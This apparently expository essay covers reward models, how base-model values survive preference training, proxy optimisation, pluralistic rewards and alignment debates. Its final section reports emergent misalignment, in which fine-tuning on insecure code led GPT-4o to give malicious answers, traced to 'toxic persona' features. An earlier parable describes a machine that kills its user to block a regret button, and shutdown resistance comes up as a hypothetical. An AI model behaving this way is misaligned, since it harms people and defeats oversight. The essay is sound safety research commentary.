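Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 10%, while Llama answers "Love" 20% of the time and "Freedom" 50%. With $\beta$ set to 1, the implicit reward is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ for "Freedom" and $\ln(1/3) = -1.10$ for "Love". Unfortunately, a junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama would get 13.8, although neither model would ever say it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

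$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p),$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. This gives 0.48 for "Freedom", −0.44 for "Love" and 0.000007 for the junk token. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Comparing the copy with the original put all ten words at the top of the ranking.

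In a comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. In all 21 pairings of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and "Love" was among the bottom two tokens.

The 21 comparisons involve only ten models and one prompt, so they are not independent confirmations. Model size does not explain the difference between Llamas and Gemmas, though, because it appears between small models as well as large ones. The gap almost always grew with model size, but this may not mean that larger models have a stronger preference relative to the alternatives. The score is weighted by probability, so the gap also widens when a model assigns more probability to its top answer.

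### Same data, different base

A resemblance between language models and reward models does not prove that one caused the other. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and settings, for two passes through the data. They used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones.

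| Base models | Comparisons used in training | Difference in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 from Unified Feedback | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 from Skywork | Narrows early, then stays |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Much reduced |
| Qwen and Llama | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team with a different loss | More than 630,000 | Remains, and is large |

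With the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the first saved copy, after 1,000 steps, and it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Until then, the two models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The source of the comparisons made little difference, but the number did, and Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

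That estimate is rough because each larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of new comparisons from that of longer training. In the Skywork run, the gap stopped narrowing during the models' first pass through the data, while they were still seeing new comparisons. More data of that kind was evidently not enough to close the gap under those settings.

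The last two rows of the table show that 100,000 is not a general threshold. The reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values. The reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on the Skywork data, and may have grown.

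### Going through the five causes

Both reward models in each retrained pair were trained on the same labeled comparisons, so the data alone cannot explain why they differ. Neither a gap in the data nor annotators with no settled value can therefore be the whole explanation.

The data may still explain why the difference survived. In the privacy example, a data gap left the weight on privacy near its starting value of about zero. A reward model built on a language model starts with weightings inherited from that model. If the comparisons seldom set independence against closeness, two reward models that start with different weightings will keep much of the difference. This would explain why more data helped, but Christian and colleagues did not count how many comparisons in either dataset involve this trade-off. That count, the third test described earlier, would be the easiest addition to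 their study.

The annotators may well have had no settled view on whether love is greater than freedom. In that case, each family's ranking would reflect a preference the annotators never expressed, and neither ranking would be a mistake. If they did have a firm view, at least one family's ranking misrepresents it. To find out, the investigator would have to ask the annotators the same questions twice and check whether their answers were consistent.

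A missing feature is unlikely. When the question changed from the greatest thing to the worst, both families moved the two kinds of word in opposite directions, so both can tell them apart. The scores responded to the change, so the models also use this information rather than just representing it. A form limit is even less likely, because a model that gives each reply one number can rank "love" above or below "freedom", and models of this form did both.

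The remaining explanation is that the reward models inherited a weighting from their base models that the data did not overwrite. In the terms used for Alex's case, this belongs with missing values rather than representational limits, although neither family of models lacks either value outright. The Qwen result is the main reason for caution, because a representational limit would also produce a gap that more data does not close. But Christian and colleagues trained only LoRA's added weights, and training the whole network might close the gap.

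The word "pretraining" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the retraining began from instruction-trained models, which Meta and Google had already trained further after pretraining. The pretrained versions lean the same way, so the difference probably began in pretraining, but the later training may have strengthened it. Retraining from the pretrained versions would show how much the later training contributed.

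### Beyond one-word answers

Reward models learn from full replies, often hundreds of words long, so a single word is an unusual input. The base model's influence may be strongest on such inputs, where the preference data offer the least guidance. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using a method from jailbreak research, and the results resembled the single-word ones. But such searches tend to find strings that nobody would write, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary replies.

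Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, provide better evidence, though about policies rather than reward models. In their test, a taster would give a cake, for example, one star out of five, and the model chooses which of eight phrases, such as "not amazing", the taster would say to the baker. From many of these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model puts on being informative, on being kind, and on appearing to be a certain kind of speaker.

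The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters on two preference datasets, using two training methods on each. Under every combination, the Qwen models put more weight on being informative than the Llama models did. The models' value weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The choice of dataset also changed these weights, but it did not make the two families converge. The exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that a model tries to project, which ended near the same value for both families after PPO training.

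This supports the general claim that a base model's weighting can survive preference training, but it does not support reading "communion" as a broad concern for other people. The Qwen-based reward model leaned most strongly towards communion words, yet the Qwen policies generally put less weight on kindness than the Llama ones. The studies used different model sizes and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a model's score for the word "love" isn't a sound basis for predicting how it will treat someone who is disappointed.

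A closer test would give the retrained reward models full replies to ordinary requests. For example, someone might ask whether to take a job abroad or stay near an ageing parent. The two replies would match in length, tone and quality of advice, but one would stress independence and the other closeness. If the Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differed, the finding would extend to the kind of text that reward models normally score.

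### Testing the reward head

Christian and colleagues say that tools for looking inside models are needed to show how the inheritance works. In one respect this is easier for a reward model than for a chatbot, because the last step, the reward head, is just a weighted sum:

$$r = w\cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$, $w$ and $b$ are the activations, weights and constant, as in a linear probe. Because the head is new, the base model can affect the reward only through the activations. Perhaps the head learns a general direction for "good answer" from the comparisons, and "freedom" already lies further along it in Llama than in Gemma. An investigator could check this by freezing both base models and training only the heads on the same comparisons. If the gap were as large as before, that would mean the inherited activations are enough to produce it.

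Another approach is to measure how much each part of the network adds to the score. The library *reward-lens* can divide a reward exactly among the layers because the reward is a linear sum of their contributions. In a Llama-based reward model from Skywork, the last layers contributed most, but on one pair of replies, swapping activations had the largest effects in the first layers. Across three pairs, the average correlation between the two measures was −0.26.

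The library can also steer a reward model along a concept's direction. In the Skywork model, the reward rose linearly with the strength of the steering. Adding a direction just before a weighted sum always produces a straight line, so this result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model represents these concepts linearly. Adding "confidence" or "hedging" raised the reward by similar amounts, although the two are near opposites, probably because the directions share something else, such as fluent writing. Tests of agency and communion could have the same problem.

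Changing the head is stronger evidence. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, find a direction $C$ in the activations that varies with an attribute such as length, then reduce the head's dependence on it:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, moving along $C$ no longer changes the score. Across five reward models, combining several such edits raised accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests in which style and quality can conflict. Policies trained with one of the edited models were less wordy and less sycophantic, so at least some edits to a head also affect a policy's behaviour.

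To test the inherited weighting, the investigator would find $C$ from matched replies that differ in whether they express agency or communion. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 in both models would be a weak test, because neither model would then distinguish replies along $C$, and the gap would shrink almost automatically. Moving the Llama-based model only part of the way towards Gemma's weighting would be more informative. If communion words and full replies not used to find $C$ then rose in its ranking, while its accuracy on unrelated comparisons held steady, $C$ would very likely mediate the difference between the models. Equally large edits along random directions would serve as a control.

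Several teams have built tools that could make such an edit more precise:

- Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the reward as a weighted sum of features that a language model has described in words. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe replies to safety questions and left other scores largely unchanged. The descriptions can be loose, however. One feature labelled as covering privacy and ethics also responds to "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."
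- Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, switch off features inside the network instead of editing the head. They found that a feature dictionary made for the base model still describes the first ten layers of Llama-based reward models well but fails in later ones. An investigator can therefore compare a reward model with its base feature by feature only in the early layers, which may be too early for something as abstract as communion.
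- *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works on individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with a known bias, and asks what the rewards would be if two replies were equal in that respect.

The diagnosis could still be correct if the edit fails. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) removed single directions from the activations just before the head, which for a linear head is the same as the edit above with $\lambda = 1$. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but had limited effect on sycophancy and on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. A leaning towards agency or communion may be more like these last two, spread over too many directions for a single edit to remove.

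## Matching the repair to the cause

Editing a reward head can fix a failure only if the activations already represent the value. Other causes need other repairs. Choosing the wrong repair wastes money, and it may also leave the value out of the reward. Developers then train a policy to maximize that reward, and the harder they train it, the more they are likely to damage any value the reward omits.

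### What happens to a value that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a limited resource forces trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

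Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that these start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that the robot treats the attributes within each pair equally:

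| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, but past the middle row it does increasing harm. As revenue rises, each further point uses more attention, and as diversity falls, the robot must give up more of it to free the same amount of attention. In the last step, the proxy rises by 0.14 and true utility falls by 1.86.

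The general theorem needs two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. If both hold, the robot eventually drives utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The recommender is a milder case, because pushing diversity below zero would free no more attention, so the loss stops at 14.14.

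Helpfulness and discretion compete in a similar way when a colleague asks about Alex, and the research agents in the MosaicLeaks study leaked more after training for task success alone. The theorem applies whether privacy is missing because it never varied in the data or because the inputs cannot express it. But it describes what happens in the limit, not how soon. It also assumes that the attributes compete for a resource, and some values may not.

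A small error in a reward can do as much damage as an omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a true reward of −1, on the way to a goal worth a large reward M. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state a value of M/20, an agent that maximises its average learned reward stays there, with a true average reward of −1, because going on to the goal commits it to a very long stretch without reward.

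### Whether losing one value loses everything

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* goes further, arguing that some human values are so important that a future missing just one of them would be worth almost nothing. The main example is boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly every human value except this one, and so replays a single highly optimised experience forever. Another imagined mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has.

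The essay doesn't claim that every omission is this bad, and most of its supporting argument is in Yudkowsky's earlier posts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supplies part of the missing argument by showing how strong optimisation can ruin an omitted value even when the rest of the objective is right, but it doesn't show that human values meet its conditions.

One reply is to limit the optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind, and the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model is a mild version. If the recommender's designers stopped at the middle row, they would get the best possible result from a bad proxy. But it is hard to know when to stop by watching only the proxy, because it improves steadily all the way down the table.

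Another approach is to make the system uncertain about its objective. A system that treats its objective as possibly incomplete has a reason to ask for guidance, or to leave alone whatever the objective doesn't mention. This works well for a data gap, where the system has the feature but lacks the data to set its weight, and less well when the feature is missing. The robot that carried coffee could detect that its features explained a person's push badly, but it could not ask about distance from the person's body because it had no feature for that distance.

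The most practical reply is that people can correct the objective later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this too, with mixed results. If the robot may waste resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person can react, the person can guarantee some improvement by naming the attributes that currently offer the most utility per unit of resource and updating the list as the world changes. In the recommender, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. If the robot can also hold every unnamed attribute constant, the person can steer it to the best possible state by naming, at each update, the attribute that offers the most utility per unit of resource and the one that offers the least. The robot then reduces the second to increase the first.

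These guarantees assume that the person can see the omitted attributes and that the robot doesn't obstruct the updates. They don't refute Yudkowsky's essay, because it is about a future in which nobody can make corrections any more. Today, a developer can still correct a reward model that favours leaks if they change the right thing.

### Repairs when the system could have had the value

The table pairs each cause with repairs that can work and a tempting one that cannot:

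| Cause | Repairs that can work | Tempting but wrong repair | Result of the wrong repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Comparisons chosen to differ in the value | More data from the usual source | Very slow progress |
| Unused representation | Further training, written principles, another base model | New inputs | The score ignores them too |
| Missing feature | New inputs or features | More comparisons | A more precise estimate of the wrong weights |
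| Form limit | History in the state, several rewards, a distribution over rewards | More comparisons or richer features | Greater confidence in the same error |
| No settled value | Deliberation, or a decision by someone accountable | More annotators | A policy that turns chance into habit |

For a data gap, the choice of pairs matters far more than their number. In the earlier count, 10,000 comparisons contained 30 that differed in privacy, which left a standard error of 0.66 on the privacy weight. To reduce this to 0.2, a developer could collect about 100,000 more comparisons from the same source, about 500 agreement pairs, or about 115 well-chosen conflict pairs. The conflict pairs are the better choice as long as the rest of the data already fixes the weight on helpfulness. Otherwise, the model could fit them by putting a negative weight on helpfulness.

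An unused representation should be easier to repair, since the model already distinguishes a betrayal from a permitted disclosure and training only has to connect that distinction to the score. A few comparisons may be enough, but they may not be if the base model's own weighting is the obstacle. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, some differences between base models survived more than 100,000 comparisons, so switching to another base model could take less work than continuing to train the old one. However, a new base model has its own biases, so the developer needs to run the full set of tests on it, including the conversations in which sharing is fine.

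When a feature is missing, the developer has to supply it. This may mean adding the recipient to the prompt, training layers that were frozen, or computing something the network failed to compute, such as the completed scratch in Tien and colleagues' itch-scratching task. The training pairs must also vary in the new feature, or its weight will stay at its initial value. When the missing feature concerns privacy, supplying it can create a new risk. To judge whether a colleague may hear about Alex's illness, the system may need a record of whom Alex has already told, and it could leak that record.

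### More than one reward

Some form limits have simple repairs. If the reward should depend on earlier events, the developer can add history to its input. If it should treat disclosure differently when Alex has consented, the developer can add a term for the combination of disclosure and consent. Limits that come from pooling many people's choices are harder to remove, and more data doesn't help. In the Pell Grant example, a single reward scores the grant information at −1.39, although mentioning it does more good than harm on average. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of that estimate from 0.25 to 0.025, which only makes the developer more certain of the wrong sign.

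Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a general result of this kind. They assume that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. With unlimited data, the distance between the parameters of the single reward and those that fit group $u$ is still at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand apart from the others', and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features. The floor is highest for small groups with distinctive preferences.

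Their repair has two stages. They begin with one reward model per group, without knowing who belongs to which group. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains a single policy. At each step it finds the group that currently gets the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. This aims at

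$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u].$$

*MPO* (2025) describes the max-min rule as a generalisation of methods that add up several rewards with fixed weights. In effect, the rule uses whichever weights make the total lowest.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the majority was ten times larger, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. They then had GPT-4 compare the trained policies' answers with those of the original seven-billion-parameter model. Averaged over three datasets, the minority preferred the max-min policy's answers to the original model's 57% of the time. For a policy trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the figure was 45%.

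That comparison favors the method, because the max-min policy appears to have learned from groups of equal size. A single reward trained on equal groups had a win rate of 53%, and each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so a difference of four points could easily be chance. The clustering results are more convincing, because the algorithm had sorted every simulated annotator correctly after four rounds.

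The max-min rule has another problem, which more data cannot solve. It compares rewards between groups, but Bradley-Terry data reveal only differences in reward within each group. Suppose we subtract 10 from every reward of the low-income students in the Pell Grant example. Nothing they would choose changes, but the rule's verdict does:

| Scale for low-income users | Reply | High-income users | Low-income users | Lower of the two |
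|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mention the grant | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Original | Leave it out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by 10 | Mention the grant | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shifted by 10 | Leave it out | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Following the rule means leaving the grant out on the original scale, which fails the group the rule was meant to protect, but mentioning it about nine times in ten on the shifted scale. To identify the worst-off group, someone must first decide what counts as being equally well off.

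### Helping a minority that supplied little data

Separate reward models also divide the data, which hurts the smallest group most. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by having the groups share part of the model. They write each group's reward parameters as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where $B$ describes a set of traits that all groups care about to some degree and $w_u$ says how much weight group $u$ gives each trait. In practice, this means adding one shared layer to the language model and then a separate output for each group. Everyone's comparisons help to train $B$.

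According to their analysis, the error in each group's reward shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, instead of the square root of the number from that group. With 10,000 comparisons and a 1% minority, that would make the minority's error about ten times smaller. This seems optimistic, because the minority's weights $w_u$ still have to be learned from its own 100 comparisons. The real gain should depend on how much the groups have in common.

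In one experiment, a simulated majority wanted short, correct solutions to school maths problems, and a minority wanted correct solutions with long step-by-step explanations. The table shows how often each policy's answers suited the minority better than those of a policy trained on the true rewards:

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
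| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-percentage-point difference in the second row, and it is probably not typical. MaxMin-RLHF did four times better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot between training runs. Once the minority supplied 15% of the data, separate reward models did better than shared ones. On a film-review task, though, the shared model was ahead by 1 to 8 points at every proportion. Sharing therefore looks worth trying when a group supplies 10% of the data or less, but developers need to know which group each annotator belongs to or run the clustering step first.

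### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can also represent disagreement without sorting people into groups, by giving each reply a range of values as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. In the version that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study, each reply has a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

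$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone cannot determine both numbers, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two yes-or-no labels for each reply: whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are set at 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", a reply judged acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time has a mean $r$ of 1 and a spread $s$ of 1. A reply judged acceptable only 69% of the time but still good 50% of the time has the same mean but a spread of 2, so it is more divisive. A cautious developer can then rank replies by a low point in their range, such as $r - s$, which puts the less divisive reply first. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ranking replies by lower points in the range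 led to better choices.

In reward models trained from a three-billion-parameter Llama on the MultiPref dataset, the extra labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to 80.4%. On PPE-P, another test, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Adding a spread without the extra labels made little difference on either test. Half of the labels worked nearly as well as the full set, and they cost little to produce because they came from language models or an existing reward model. But that means the new model learned from a stronger one, which could explain much of the improvement. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same labels would be a useful control.

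A spread can repair some form limits but not others. It works well for Chang's desserts, where people prefer pie with cream to plain pie 95% of the time but split evenly between the sorbet and either pie. With means of 0 for the plain pie, 1 for the pie with cream and 0.5 for the sorbet, a small spread for the pies and a spread of 5 for the sorbet, the model predicts 95% for the two pies and 54% for each comparison that should be even. The best Bradley-Terry model predicted 79% and 66%. A spread can't repair a cycle, because the reply with the higher mean always wins the majority, so deflecting would still need a higher mean than itself.

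Richer features don't help with that cycle either, because Dana, Eli and Farah's combined preferences over the three replies about Alex would still be circular. Separate rewards do fit their choices, since each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the policy must still choose what to tell the colleague. Suppose each annotator gets 2 from their favourite reply, 1 from the next and 0 from the last. Always giving the same reply would leave someone with 0, so the max-min rule picks each reply a third of the time and gives everyone an average of 1. The assistant then reveals everything about Alex's illness in one conversation out of three, which is hard to defend even though the new objective has removed the error in predicting what the annotators choose.

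### A reward for each person

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and argues that models should learn what each user wants. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a pooled reward favours directness for everyone, although a model could easily give both groups what they prefer. Developers can put a user's stated preferences and past conversations into the prompt, learn a short numerical summary of each user, or train a small set of extra weights per user. They can also split the reward into shared and individual parts. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark.

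The risks of personalisation include models that only confirm what users already believe, hold users to values they would have outgrown, or learn to manipulate them. Gârbacea proposes personalising only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

Personalised rewards can repair a failure to serve different users. Gârbacea describes personalisation as helping people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off, which is plausible for tone or technical depth. The claim fails for a value like privacy, because the person whose interests are at stake may not be the user. The colleague who asks about Alex would be happier with a model that has learned how much the colleague enjoys gossip, so protecting Alex has to be one of the shared limits.

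### What direct preference optimisation and written principles avoid

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no reward head that could fail to use what the activations contain, so it avoids that source of error. But it still assumes the Bradley-Terry model and gives each reply a single implicit reward. It also learns from the same comparisons, so it has the same data gaps. Chakraborty and colleagues list it among the methods affected by their result about minorities.

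Suppose that before DPO, a model deflects 20% of the time, hints 30% and tells everything 50%. Dana, Eli and Farah's choices form a cycle, so the best single reward for them gives all three replies the same score. DPO therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, however many comparisons it gets. The model still reveals the illness half the time, a rate set entirely by its earlier training.

Training on written principles changes the source of the data. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), for example, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to a list of principles. It then judges which of two replies follows a principle better, and those judgements train a reward model. A principle about keeping confidences can cover cases that no annotator compared, so this training can fill a gap in the data. It may also help when a model represents privacy but doesn't use that representation,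 by turning what the model can explain about privacy into training data about how to act.

Adding principles doesn't supply a missing feature, because the model must still be able to recognise a breach of confidence. Its judgements also still train a single reward, so the limits of the reward's form remain. Principles can also conflict. If the list includes "be helpful" and "protect people's privacy" but doesn't specify which takes priority when the colleague asks, the model's judgements will reflect whatever weighting it learned in earlier training.

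### Someone has to choose

Every richer objective in this section leaves a decision open. The max-min rule favours the worst-off group, and Chakraborty and colleagues chose it on egalitarian grounds, not because the data required it. A developer who uses a spread must decide how much to penalise disagreement, and one who personalises must decide where the shared limits lie. Gârbacea argues that no method of pooling preferences is neutral between values, citing Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't transfer formally to RLHF, as Gârbacea concedes, but the Pell Grant example supports the conclusion without it. Adding up benefits favours mentioning the grant, counting votes favours leaving it out, and the max-min rule can favour either.

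This objection is correct, but it doesn't justify keeping the single reward, which involves the same choice but leaves it implicit. With several rewards, a developer can at least state the rule, and the people affected can argue with it.

The need for a decision is clearest when the annotators had no settled value. Adding their choices to the training data then does harm. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin to choose between deflecting and hinting. By chance alone, the estimated difference in reward will typically be about 0.2 either way. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the reply chosen more often by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7. A model that used the two replies equally often would then choose that one 88% of the time, and an observer would think it had a firm view. Hiring more annotators shrinks the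 accidental difference but never produces a preference that the annotators don't have.

When annotators have no settled view, deliberation may produce one. The developer can tell them who Alex is and what happened after the leak, let them discuss it, and ask again later to see whether their new answers last. If they do, the developer can train on those answers. If people still have no view or remain divided, somebody has to decide. For an assistant in a clinic, that could be the person responsible for patient confidentiality. They can write a rule that the assistant doesn't discuss anyone's health without that individual's consent, give the reasons, and answer for the consequences. The developer can then train on the written rule, and patients who think it is wrong will know whom to ask to change it.

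## Whether understanding human values makes a system easier to align

If language models usually fail on a value because they don't use their representation of it, the cause should be one of the easier ones to repair, which seems like good news for AI alignment in general. Writers on AI safety disagree about how good the news is, partly because many of them are thinking about future systems far more capable than the people who train them.

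### Knowing and caring

An old slogan for the pessimistic view is "the genie knows but doesn't care." Suppose someone asks a superintelligent machine to fulfil human values and the result is a disaster. On this view, the machine was too clever to have misunderstood the request, so it must have been pursuing something else. Its programmers chose its goal before they or the machine understood human values well, and it keeps pursuing that goal long after it could explain the mistake. The programmers can't just tell it to adopt better values once it understands them, because they would have to define "better" in the instruction.

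The parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes the Outcome Pump, a machine that understands nothing and resets time until events match its user's specification. It has a regret button, and the specification counts pressing the button as a terrible outcome. When the user reaches for it, a burning beam kills them before they can press it, an outcome the specification rates very highly. On the pessimistic view, a machine that understood the user could do the same, unless its understanding also changed what it was trying to bring about.

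Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. Many different motives could produce the same behaviour today but lead to different behaviour once the AI can reshape the world. Even an AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant wishes without safeguards, including the first wish to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think developers must list every human value. They accept that someone could in principle build an AI that does what people mean, but they doubt that current training methods can produce one.

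In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that a part of alignment once thought hard had been solved, because models could judge outcomes as people do. Critics replied that getting human values into a model's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that preferences were always the problem. Pessimists were indeed saying this clearly by 2013, but in 2008 Yudkowsky had called the real problem one of communication, because no training data could fully specify a category like "good". Data now seem to specify it much better than he suggested. The 2008 and 2013 claims are compatible if a system must grasp the category while its developers can still shape its goals. Language models seem to do this for everyday values, although the pointers problem remains, and nobody knows whether they grasp what people would value after long reflection.

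It is also unclear how predicting differs from preferring in a language model. The removal tests described earlier partly clarify the distinction, because if removing information makes a model leak more, that information is hard to call a mere prediction. A pessimist could still argue that some stronger preference would override it in other circumstances, but that is a claim about how the model generalises.

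The philosopher Joe Carlsmith emphasises the order in which a model learns things. Natural selection could not make humans directly motivated by inclusive genetic fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. A language model learns about honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before developers begin to shape its conduct, so they can train it towards concepts it already has. Carlsmith grants that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that early concepts are more likely to structure its motives. He also argues that anyone who treats bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier.

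Carlsmith thinks the motives of AIs built with current methods may well turn out strange, and accepts that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals hard enough would create a nearly worthless future. But developers could instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and rejects options such as resisting shutdown. Carlsmith expects this approach to tolerate more error, much as an image classifier can be reliable in practice despite making mistakes that no person would make.

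Both sides therefore expect capable models to understand human values. They disagree about whether training can make a model act on a concept it already has, and whether the model will still do so in new situations. Some models recognise that a rule is unjust and still refuse to help anyone get around it. This shows that a model can understand a value without acting on it, but not how hard it is to train a model to act on the values it understands.

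### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the requests asked for the same insecure code for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it.

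Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and also with reinforcement learning. To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after training. From 2.1 million features they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then steered the model with each one.

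Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad examples strengthens the nasty ones because they would give such answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web pages about villains and domination.

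Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether a model has this structure before the bad training begins. Nadaf ran the same replies through an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful speaker. Any difference in the model's activity therefore came from the description of the speaker. The directions computed from these differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Removing them throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

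The result of adding the directions is more convincing than that of removing them, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing left to spread. Nadaf's model had already been through instruction training, so the structure may not have come from pretraining. In this model, insecure code for teaching purposes led to at least as many misaligned answers as unexplained insecure code, so Betley and colleagues' control did not replicate.

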